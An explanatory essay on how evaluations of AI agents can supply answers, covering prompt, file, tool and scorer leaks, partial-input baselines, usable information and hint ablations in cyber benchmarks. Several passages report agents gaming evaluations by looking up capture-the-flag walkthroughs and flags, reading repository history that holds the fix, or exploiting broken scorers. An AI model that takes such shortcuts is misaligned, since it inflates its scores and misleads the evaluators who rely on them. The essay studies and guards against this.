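# Separating information supplied by the task from capability contributed by the agent

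## What does it mean to say the task supplied the answer?

Developers, governments and customers treat the number of tasks an AI system completes in an evaluation as a measure of what the system can do. This assumes that the system did all the work, but every task comes with some information, such as instructions, files or a description of the problem, which may already contain part of the answer. Psychologists have known about this problem for more than a century. Their standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from his questioners.

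In 1904 the German press was full of stories about Clever Hans, a horse that answered questions by tapping a hoof and seemed to read, count, add and know the calendar. His owner, Mr. von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to reason. Others credited smell, magnetism or thought-waves. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he settled the matter by having people ask the horse questions whose answers they did not know.

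Pfungst tested the horse Hans with number cards that no person present could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 such tests, and in 98% of 42 tests where the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated the tests knowing the answers. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test, so fatigue could not explain the failures.

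To find out what Hans was using, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and found that questioners unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw the jerk, which took remarkable eyesight but no arithmetic.

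Removing a cue completely was hard. With smaller blinders, Hans still got 24% right when he supposedly could not see, and in more than a third of those tests Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen. Hans also named the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, apparently without help, but it later turned out that his keeper had been standing by and knew those dates.

AI evaluators call this method input ablation: they remove or alter one part of the input and measure how performance changes. (The hypothesis-only baseline in language research, where a model sees only the second of two sentences, is a direct descendant.)

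### Agents, benchmarks and hints

A language model is a program that has learned to continue a text by training on a vast body of text. An agent is a system that can plan and act towards a goal with little human help. Most agents today consist of a language model inside a scaffold, the software that prompts the model, gives it tools and chooses what it sees. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's inputs come partly from the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that provides the model, so even working out what the agent saw can take some effort.

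Many of the disputed results come from computer security, where a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its makers meant to prevent. A proof of concept is an input or short program that shows the flaw is real by triggering it. In a capture-the-flag task, the organisers hide a string of characters, called the flag, inside a deliberately weak system, and participants show that they got in by retrieving it.

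A hint is any information that narrows the agent's search for the solution, whether or not the evaluator meant it to. Information levels are versions of one task that differ only in how much they tell the agent. For example, in a zero-day setting the agent must find the vulnerability without being given any information about it, while in a one-day setting it gets public information about a known vulnerability, such as a description or the patch. Uplift is a different comparison, between people or systems with the AI and comparable ones without it.

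### How information gets in

The most direct way for a task to supply the answer is through the prompt, the text that sets the task. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 records of agent runs. One task involved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order. The prompt named an optimal network whose design was already public. The agent wrote out the published design and received full marks, and the record contains no sign of a search.

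Files are a second channel through which a task can supply the answer. An agent that repairs software works in a copy of the code, and that copy may include the project's later history, which contains the repair. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that users of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, caught agents looking there. The arrangement of data can also reveal the answer. In one test of causal discovery, the task of working out which variables influence which, the program that generated the data always listed causes before effects. Shao and colleagues found that a method that relied on this order scored 0.639 with it and 0.018 without it. The order was a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer without requiring the ability the test is meant to measure.

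Tools give an agent access to information outside the task, especially on the web. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the US government's evaluation records and found models looking up walkthroughs and flags for capture-the-flag challenges. Successes of this kind made up at least 0.3% of the records for one cyber benchmark. That share is small, but the effect varies between tests. According to NIST, when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked a site that hosts many benchmarks, scores fell by about 15%.

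The scaffold can leak information even when the agent does nothing unusual. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an official scaffold for a customer-service benchmark included real test items among its worked examples, a flaw discovered only after the evaluations had finished. A person who points the agent to the promising file, or picks the best of ten attempts, also supplies information by doing some of the searching. For claims of scientific discovery, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) therefore recommends fixing and recording the human contributions and the available information before anyone knows the result.

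Then there is the scorer. If an agent can submit repeatedly and see its score each time, it can work towards the hidden answer much as one plays a game of hot and cold. Shao and colleagues measure such effects with a simple difference,

G = S(exploit) − S(intended),

where the first term is the score with the shortcut and the second is the score on the same task without it. In one case where feedback revealed the target, G was 0.835. The largest gap in their comparison, 1.00, came from a broken scorer that gave full credit to an empty submission. Evaluators can catch that sort of fault with a null agent, a trivial program that does nothing or gives a fixed response, run to see what score a test awards for no ability.

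### The disputed case of memory

The remaining channel is what the model retains from training. This may not count as a leak, since training is meant to put knowledge into a model, and we don't discount a surgeon's skill because the surgeon learned anatomy from a book. The audit rubric in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) flags answers that reach the agent through the prompt, tool definitions, earlier turns, tool results or unintended web searches, but it counts independent recall as the agent's own work. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise describes contamination, the presence of test material in training data, as "not inherently negative".

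*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes two hypothetical models that solve the same school mathematics problem. One has seen 3 similar problems and the other 10,000. The first may have had to reason through the problem, while the second may only have completed a familiar pattern, so the same correct answer is weaker evidence of reasoning in the second model.

A memory seems to count as capability, rather than a supplied answer, if it would help with the next task. Knowing how a class of bug arises helps with bugs that nobody has found yet, whereas remembering the flag from a published challenge helps only with that challenge. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes much the same distinction between remembering an answer and learning how to answer. The distinction is harder to apply in practice, because an evaluator cannot delete a memory as readily as a file. Writing new problems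 helps, but the paper notes that generating them from a template does not prove that they were absent from a large training corpus.

### Recognising, reproducing, finding

Hints differ in how much work they leave to the solver. Suppose three people are asked to factor 8,051. The first is told that it equals 83 × 97, and only has to recognise the solution, which one multiplication can confirm. The second is told that it is a little less than 90 squared and that writing it as a difference of two squares will split it. This person has to reproduce the solution from a description, which takes some algebra: 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7). The third gets no hint and has to find a method as well. All three end up with the same two numbers, so a scorer that checks only the numbers gives them the same mark.

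*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) measures how much of the difficulty of scientific modelling lies in finding the form of the equations. Its agents investigate simulated systems by running experiments on a budget and proposing equations, with no indication of the form those equations take. Most earlier benchmarks for discovering equations supply much of that form. In 268 of the 490 investigations where the agents failed, the true equations passed the final tests once their coefficients were fitted to the data the agent had collected. So in over half the failures, the data were good enough but the agent had not found the right form. A benchmark that supplied the form would not have tested whether agents could find it.

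Ji and colleagues also examined whether having a correct model of one system helps an agent solve a related system with the same mechanism. Agents with a correct model solved the related system in 15 of 42 attempts, and agents without one in 5 of 64. Some of the agents with a correct model had discovered it themselves, so they may simply have been more capable. But their advantage nearly vanished on control systems that lacked the shared mechanism (2 of 42 against 1 of 64), which suggests that the information itself accounted for much of the improvement on the related system.

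The boundaries are not sharp. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes an attempt to have agents reproduce thirteen astrophysics papers from *Nature*. Eleven of the papers had at least one gap that left the route from data to result open to more than one reading, so following the description still took judgement. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) withhold the method, giving agents only the research question from a published study and having them rediscover its finding. The agents still learn that the question is worth asking, and identifying such questions may be a large part of what a scientist contributes.

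### The agent's contribution as a comparison

An evaluator can't split a single score into a share for the task and a share for the agent, because a success may need both. But the evaluator can vary one and hold the other fixed. In the invented example below, two agents attempt the same cyber tasks, and the hint is a description of the vulnerability.

| | With the hint | Without the hint |
|---|---|---|
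| Stronger agent | 60% | 20% |
| Weaker agent | 55% | 1% |

Each row shows how much the hint raised one agent's score, which was 40 points for the stronger agent and 54 for the weaker. The difference within a column is what the stronger agent contributes beyond the weaker when both have the same information. That difference is 5 points with the hint (left column) and 19 without it (right column). The left column supports the claim that the two agents are about equally good at exploiting a flaw once they know of it, and with 100 tasks a 5-point gap would be within the range of chance. The claim that one agent can find flaws and the other practically cannot is supported by the right column.

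To see why the hint closes the gap, suppose that success takes two independent steps, finding the flaw and then using it. The hint makes the first step certain, so the hinted scores in the left column measure only the second. Dividing the unhinted score by the hinted one gives the chance of finding the flaw: 20/60, or one in three, for the stronger agent, and 1/55, under 2%, for the weaker. In real tasks the steps may not be independent, because flaws that are easy to find may also be easy to use. But two agents can differ about eighteenfold in finding the flaw, the step that matters most, and still look nearly equal in a report that gives only the hinted scores.

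On the diagonal, the weaker agent with the hint (55%) beats the stronger agent without it (20%). This comparison cannot rank the agents because both the agent and the hint change. The argument over whether small models found the same vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Claude Mythos depends in large part on a comparison of this kind.

Real results need not follow the invented pattern. In *Visual Cipher Bench*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave three models ten picture puzzles, three times each with a hint that stated the puzzle's core rule and three times each without it. With the hint, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 70.0% for GPT-6 Astra and from 13.3% to 66.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only from 0% to 16.7% for the weaker GPT-6 Luna. The hint widened the gap between Luna and the other two because Luna often could not apply the rule even when given it. Thirty attempts per model in each condition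 is a small sample. The study also tested a control hint, which described how to represent the puzzle without stating the rule. This control is worth copying because any extra text might help an agent a little. Across the three models, the control hint raised accuracy from 12.2% to 16.7%, while the rule hint raised it to 51.1%.

A hint can also lead an agent to a wrong answer. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), a warning about corrupted data led an agent to abandon a correct answer to a question that the corruption did not affect. Without the warning, the agent answered correctly in two of five trials.

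### When the hint belongs in the test

A hint is not necessarily a defect in a test. A programmer who gives an agent a bug to fix usually has a bug report, and an attacker who reads security bulletins has descriptions of known flaws. A test that withheld this information would not match their situation. Shao and colleagues agree that using available information is not invalid in itself, but say it becomes misleading when it replaces the ability that the score is supposed to represent. NIST likewise judges a solution by whether it departs from the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood about the rules.

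Kirgis and colleagues distinguish evaluating an agent from using it. A customer who uses an agent wants the result, but in an evaluation nobody needs the answer, which is usually known already, and the run is useful only for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere. If the agent succeeded because the repair was in the project's history, the prediction fails for any project whose bug is still open. They reply on these grounds to the stronger view that "a win is a win", which holds that an agent that finds an unforeseen shortcut has shown a capability and that evaluators shouldn't prescribe the route. They say this view confuses evaluation with use.

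So which column matters depends on whether the agent would have the hint. Once a flaw's description is public, an organisation that has not yet installed the patch should worry about the weaker agent's 55%. The 1% is the figure for judging whether that agent could have found the flaw before anyone published it.

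## What does it show when a model succeeds with part of the input removed?

A test can include or leave out a bug report, but other parts of a task seem essential, such as the question to be answered or the X-ray to be interpreted. A partial-input baseline is the score a model reaches when the evaluator withholds one of these parts. If the score stays well above chance, either the remaining input contains a clue to the answer or the model has seen the item before.

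The best-known early baselines of this kind come from natural language inference (NLI), which many researchers treated as a test of language understanding. The system reads two sentences, called the premise and the hypothesis, and decides how they are related. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so the label is entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false, so the label is contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" could be true or false, so the label is neutral.

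The labels describe a relation between two sentences, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained such a model on SNLI, a collection of more than half a million sentence pairs. The model did little more than count words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for giving every item the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, against about 35% for the most common label.

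### How the clues got in

To create SNLI, crowd workers (people doing small paid tasks online) read the caption of a photograph and wrote one hypothesis for each label. They seem to have fallen into habits. To write something certainly true, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dogs" with "animals" or "beach" with "outdoors". To write something false, they used words like "nobody" or described people as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the captions described dogs. For a neutral sentence, they often added a purpose or an adjective, which made it longer, and half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words were neutral.

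The example with the two dogs comes from the workers' instructions. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the workers learned some of these habits from it, since it replaces "dogs" with "animals" and "a field" with "outdoors", and adds a stick to catch.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten NLI datasets. On six of them, the hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label. On one, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which was given both sentences, scored 80.6%. The result on a dataset about adjectives shows why the chance level matters. The hypothesis-only model scored 85.3% there by giving every item the most common label, which was correct for 85.3% of them.

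Some clues in the hypothesis draw on knowledge of the world rather than quirks of the data. One of the ten datasets includes the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which a reader who knows some biology will lean towards calling true whatever the premise is. Poliak and colleagues accept that such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language. A model that has learned that "nobody" tends to mark a contradiction is instead using a quirk of the data. Both kinds of clue raise the baseline score, so an evaluator cannot tell from the score alone which kind the model used.

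Gururangan and colleagues then sorted the test items into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only model got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They re-scored three leading systems that were given both sentences. The best system scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On one of the MultiNLI test sets, it scored 77.0% overall and 64.1% on the hard items. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the field had overestimated its progress, and I see no reason to disagree based on these figures.

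The 72.7% also counts in the systems' favour. The hard items are the ones the baseline got wrong, so a system that merely copied the baseline would have scored zero on them. These systems were evidently using the premise as well.

### The general recipe

The systems of 2018 are long out of date, but the method has outlived them. Researchers now call the wider problem shortcut learning, a name from a 2020 paper by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. A model in training adopts whatever rule predicts the answers, and an easy rule based on a stray cue may serve as well as the intended one until the cue disappears. The check for it has four steps:

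1. Choose a part of the input that the task should not be solvable without, and withhold it.
2. Set the chance level, which is the best score available from a fixed response such as the commonest label. (For agents, a null agent sets this floor.)
3. Run an existing model on what remains, or train a new one on it.
4. Re-score models that have the full input on the items where the baseline failed.

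Training a model on partial input tests something somewhat different from running an existing model on it. A trained baseline can learn the patterns of one dataset from thousands of examples, so it shows how much of the score could be obtained by exploiting the input that remains. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark with all the images removed. On the held-out questions, it outscored every frontier model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

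Frontier models do well without such training. Asadi and colleagues gave four of them the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the visual input, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. A ratio like this can mislead, because guessing also produces some correct answers. On a test with four options, a model that scores 60% with the image would score about 25% by guessing without it, and so would appear to keep 42% of its accuracy. Reporting both scores alongside the chance level is safer.

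The wording of the prompt also affects performance. The models did markedly worse when Asadi and colleagues told them that the image was missing and asked them to guess than when the prompt didn't mention that it was missing. In the second case, they often described an image in confident detail. An evaluator who uses only the prompt that discloses the missing image may therefore underestimate how much the text reveals about the answers.

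Withholding several parts of the input in turn helps locate the clue a model is using. *MedQA-MM*, a 2026 study of medical image questions, did this with thirteen configurations of open models.

In *MedQA-MM* (2026), the models' average accuracy was 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with little more than the answer options. Their success without the image therefore depended mostly on the wording of the question, and the options alone helped much less.

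### Answering without the question

In a multiple-choice test, the natural part to remove is the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models on three popular benchmarks, showing them only the answer options. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, by as much as 33 points. The largest gain came on a benchmark where people had written the right answers and a model had written the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed which answers were right.

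To test whether the models had succeeded by memory, Balepur and colleagues kept the question but put the correct answer in all four positions, so that only a model that remembered the letter could choose correctly. They found little sign of memorisation in this test or two similar ones. They also showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On two of the benchmarks, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, which suggests that they were comparing the options with each other.

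The models may also have inferred the missing question. When Balepur and colleagues asked the models to guess the question and then answer it, the models did about as well as before. The researchers examined 43 cases where one model had guessed an answerable question and reached the right answer. In 42% of these, the guessed question meant the same as the real one.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the experiment with twelve newer models, some of which write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-5 got 55.7% of a set of school science questions right from the answer options alone, where chance is about 25%. Written reasoning raised options-only scores in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and it helped more often when the models also saw the question.

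The written reasoning also gives some evidence of how the models chose. Some of it was as shallow as critics had feared, such as when one model picked "1.5" because it was the messiest number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out options that were false whatever the question was (spiders don't eat grass), or guessed the missing question. On the science questions, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time when the model then answered correctly, and 9% of the time when it answered wrongly. This evidence is weak because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and the models may have seen some questions in training.

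Reading a model's reasoning can also show which items need repair. One question asked which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, with the options a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, a model chose the car engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle.

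### Does working out the answer from the options count?

Balepur and colleagues argue that choices-only success is not always a flaw, since ruling out false statements and inferring a missing question take skill. That seems right about the model, but the score may still not measure what readers think it does. Knowing that spiders don't eat grass is useful anywhere, but being able to choose among four options helps only when somebody has already narrowed the possibilities to four. A doctor seeing a new patient isn't given such a list.

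*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) measured how much answer options help models by asking the same questions with and without them. Across 2,576 medical exam questions, twelve models averaged 82.3% accuracy with the options and 50.9% without them.

Lucky guessing explains only a small part of this fall. A model that could answer 76.4% of the questions without the options, and guessed the rest from four options, would score 76.4 + 23.6/4 = 82.3%. Removing the options would lower its score by about 6 points, but the models' scores fell by 31. The rest of the fall probably comes from recognising right answers and eliminating wrong ones, though some questions may also have several defensible answers without the list. The two models specialised for medicine lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points, so the options raised some models' scores more than others'.

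Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked the models to reconstruct each question from its options. The strongest model reconstructed about a quarter of them. It may have memorized these questions, or a distinctive set of options may be enough to suggest the case, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, the questions a model could reconstruct account for a minority of its score, since for every model the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly but could not reconstruct.

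### Removing the items that leak

Accuracy still differs greatly between easy and hard items. *BenchMarker* (2026) split twelve multiple-choice benchmarks this way and found that models could answer about half of the items from the options alone. With the full input, average accuracy was 84.5% on those items and 69.0% on the rest. An obvious fix is to delete the items that models can answer without the question.

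In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options for 11,990 items from Ukraine's official exam for would-be appellate judges, in eight random orders per item. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 items, while random guessing would be expected to do this on 0.2. Ovcharov then deleted the items Haiku got right at least five times, and a few others without enough usable replies. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items, below the 25% expected from chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on them, also without seeing the questions.

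So the deletions had fixed the test for Haiku but left it highly vulnerable to a stronger model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%, so the problem is probably not limited to one company's models.

These comparisons need a correction for position. If a model tends to answer A, and A is often right, it will beat chance without reading anything. Let qⱼ be how often the model picks position j, and kⱼ how often the right answer is there. Habit alone then earns

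habit = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + q₃k₃ + q₄k₄.

Llama 3.1 8B picked A on 92% of the items, and A was correct on 29%. Its letter preference alone would score 28.7%, almost all of the 29.2% it scored. GPT-5.6's letter preference alone would score 25.0%, so the other 26.5 points of its score must come from the content of the options.

One question asks which transactions a child under 14 may carry out alone. The right option uses the Civil Code's wording, "minor everyday transactions", while a wrong one has "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the code could recognize its wording without seeing the question. GPT-5.6 may therefore be using legal knowledge, even though it is not applying the law to a question. Ovcharov found no evidence that memory of the published exam explains the results, but did not test how well human lawyers would do from the options alone.

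Other repairs did no better. Ovcharov replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions, so that every option stated the law correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, but a score reliably below chance also carries information about the right answer. A different format did work. In a set of Swiss law exam questions, the options were references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question, and GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% without the question, no better than chance.

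### A failed baseline does not certify a test

If filtering against one model is not enough, a low baseline score should not be very reassuring either. *An Exam for Active Observers*, a set of visual puzzles, is a recent example.

In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 items with the image at its highest reasoning effort, and 2 of 85 without the image. But the run without the image used no reasoning effort, and at that setting GPT-5.5 also solved only 2 items with the image. The control therefore doesn't show what the model could extract from the question alone with reasoning.

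There is a deeper problem, which better controls of this kind would not fix. A partial-input baseline can only find clues in the part that the model sees. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made the point with an artificial NLI dataset. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and let the pair determine the label:

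| Premise code | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | F | D |
| C | D | B | F |
| E | F | D | B |

Someone who sees only A in the premise learns nothing about the label, since A appears equally often with each one. The same is true of B in the hypothesis. Someone who sees both can look up the right label in the table every time, without understanding any language. A baseline given only one of the two sentences would score at chance, so the dataset would seem sound.

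Real data contain milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one additional word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the items that had counted as hard. In one of these items, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying and the additional word was "camera". A person would see no contradiction between the two, but children near cameras in the training captions were usually smiling, and the model had apparently learned this association.

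Gururangan and colleagues had noticed another such clue. In 8.8% of entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. This overlap can be seen only by comparing the two sentences. They also warned that deleting easy items can create new clues. If "no" usually marks a contradiction and an evaluator deletes the contradictions that contain it, the word will then appear mostly with the other two labels.

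### A successful baseline does not show what the model uses

A high score with part of the input removed shows that a model could have used a shortcut, but not that it uses one when it has the full input. Similarly, a student whose textbook has the answers in the back could still complete the exercises if a teacher tore out the explanations, but that wouldn't prove the student had been copying all along.

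Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore the premise by editing it. They chose items that a simple baseline had already solved. In one, the premise described a little girl walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis contradicted it by saying that she was riding her ox in a desert. They then rewrote the premise so that the ox was carrying her through the Sahara, which makes the same hypothesis true. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

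The model Srikanth and Rudinger tested, which was trained on both sentences, usually changed its answer when the premise was edited. It was right on about 73% of 300 edited SNLI items and did about as well on 300 items from a related task. It did worst, at 42%, on items where the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. The model was therefore using the premise, though not reliably. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that high baselines justify a closer look but do not settle what a model is doing.

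The result came from one model and two closely related tasks. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this kind of test to more tasks and found that reliance on partial input depends on the task and the data. An evaluator therefore has to check whether a particular model relies on partial input in a particular test.

A contrast set is a small group of almost identical items whose right answers differ, such as the two versions of the girl and her ox. The model gets credit only if it answers every item correctly. A model that ignores the premise will give the same answer to both versions and get no credit, however well it scores on ordinary items. Contrast sets are laborious to make. Srikanth and Rudinger edited all 600 items by hand and then had a second person label them without seeing the intended answers.

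An evaluator can also make the opposite edit, moving the suspected cue without changing the right answer. If the model's answer changes to follow the cue, the model was relying on it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests models that judge where an agent's run went wrong. It moves a cue within the record of the run but leaves the error in place.

*Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to the results an agent gets from its tools. The evaluator first runs a simple text classifier on each tool's results separately, to find any that predict the right answer by themselves. The evaluator then blanks out the suspicious kind of text and, as a control, another kind that recurs routinely. If performance falls sharply only when the suspicious text is missing, the model was probably relying on it. The test isn't conclusive, because blanking out text can remove useful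 information along with the cue, or leave the model with an input unlike anything it normally sees.

### Usable information

Accuracy is a crude measure of how much a part of the input reveals about the answer, because a model that assigns the right answer a probability of 51% scores the same as one that assigns it 99%. Usable information, a measure Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, accounts for the model's confidence. It also depends on the reader. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it.

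Let V be a family of models, X the input and Y the right answer. For each item, take the probability p that the best model in the family gives to the right answer, and compute −log₂ p. This is the model's surprise, in bits. It is 0 when the model is certain and right, and 1 when the model gives the right answer a probability of one half. Write H for the average surprise over all the items. The usable information in X is the amount by which seeing X reduces it:

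I(X → Y) = H(Y without X) − H(Y with X).

Consider a hypothetical NLI test with three equally common labels. A model given no input does best by assigning each label a probability of 1/3, so its surprisal on the correct label is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Suppose the best model given only the hypothesis assigns the correct label a probability of 0.5 on every item, and the best model given both the premise and the hypothesis assigns it 0.8.

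| Input | Probability of right label | Surprise (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.333 | 1.585 | 0 |
| Hypothesis | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.585 |
| Both sentences | 0.8 | 0.322 | 1.263 |

The hypothesis alone supplies 0.585 of the 1.263 bits, or 46%. Adding the premise supplies the other 0.678.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a measure of dataset difficulty. The more usable information the input contains, the easier the dataset is for that family of models. The paper also scores single items. If the right label has a probability of 1/3 without the hypothesis and 0.9 with it, the item's score is log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.333), or about 1.43 bits. If the hypothesis misleads the model and the probability falls to 0.1, the score is −1.74 bits. These scores give a graded version of the split between easy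 and hard items.

The measure can also expose a shortcut. In a popular dataset for detecting hate speech, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that just 50 words contained most of the information that BERT, a language model from 2018, could use to predict the label. A classifier could do well on this dataset by looking for those words and miss hostility that avoids them. Finding such a shortcut requires checking where the bits come from, because the total counts information from a stray cue the same as information from the meaning of a sentence.

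The measure depends on the family of models, which helps explain why Ovcharov's deletions failed. The same answer options can hold almost no usable information for one model and a good deal for a stronger one. By the same measure, if an item consists only of its two code words, the premise and the hypothesis each carry 0 bits alone but all 1.585 bits together. An evaluator who added up the separate values would wrongly conclude that the items contain no information about the answer.

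## How much do cyber agents depend on being told where the vulnerability is?

Computer security is well suited to input ablation because an evaluator can supply or withhold separate pieces of information about a known flaw. Most known flaws have an entry in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), with a short description of what is wrong. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent built on GPT-4 on isolated copies of software with 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 87% of the flaws when given their CVE descriptions and 7% without them. Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

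With the description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%), where a flaw counts as exploited if any of five attempts worked. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one flaw (7%). The description clearly helped, but one success in 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 32%, so GPT-4's success rate without the description remains quite uncertain.

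Fang and colleagues also counted how often the agent named the right flaw without the description. It did so for 5 of the 15, but exploited only one of those. If the description had merely told the agent which flaw to attack, an agent that had worked this out for itself should have exploited about four of the five. Probably the agent had only a guess, one among several, and no reason to persist with it. (The paper adds that the agent found 55.6% of the flaws published after GPT-4's training data ends. There were 11 of these, and no whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%.)

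The crude scaffold also contributed to the 7% success rate without the description. It had 91 lines of code and no planning component, and the agent tended to settle on one type of attack and never go back to try another. The agent took about 21 actions without the description and 24 with it, although the task was much harder without it. Some of the same researchers later built teams of agents to exploit flaws that nobody had described to them. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) report that these teams did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier designs on 14 real flaws.

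### What the agent could look up

The agent could also search the web. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, each linked from the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. Most were only a few lines long. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 was probably fetching existing exploits and fitting them together. When he gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain.

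If Rohlf is right, the agent used the description mainly as a search term. The gap between 87% and 7% would then measure the value of the description plus everything an agent can find by looking it up, including finished exploits.

But Rohlf showed only that the agent could have copied. Fang and colleagues did not publish their prompts or the agent's output, so he could not check whether it did. The agent exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found exploits for 11, so at least two of its successes were on flaws for which he found none, which gives the study a little support. The agent also exploited 9 of the 11 flaws published after GPT-4's training data ends, which rules out memory for those nine but not a web search. Repeating the experiment without web access would have shown whether the agent could succeed without searching for exploits, and at the reported $3.52 per run, five attempts at all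 15 flaws would have cost under $300.

That experiment is no longer needed to show that agents can write their own exploits. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes two agents that exploited a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. No public exploits existed to copy, so the agents developed theirs by reading the source code, debugging, and trial and error. But Rohlf's objection still applies to any one-day test in which the agent has web access and nobody checks what it looked up.

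### Four levels of help

A comparison of two conditions cannot show which part of a description matters. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used four information levels and a much larger set of 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds programs random inputs to find what breaks them, had found all the flaws, and the projects had since repaired them. The agent has to write a proof of concept that crashes the version from just before the repair but not the one from just after.

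| Level | What the agent gets | Situation it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The unrepaired code | Looking for unknown flaws |
| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw | Reading a public report |
| 2 | Also a crash trace, listing the functions that were running when the program failed | Reading a report that gives the exact location |
| 3 | Also the patch and the repaired code | Studying a repair that many users have not installed |

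GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at Level 0 and 9.4% (141 of 1,507) at Level 1, which adds the description. Its success rate rose much further when it also received the crash trace and the patch. The description multiplied its success rate by 2.7, compared with 13 in the GPT-4 study. The effect may be smaller partly because the description leaves the agent so much work. The typical description is 24 words long, and the typical program has nearly 390,000 lines of code.

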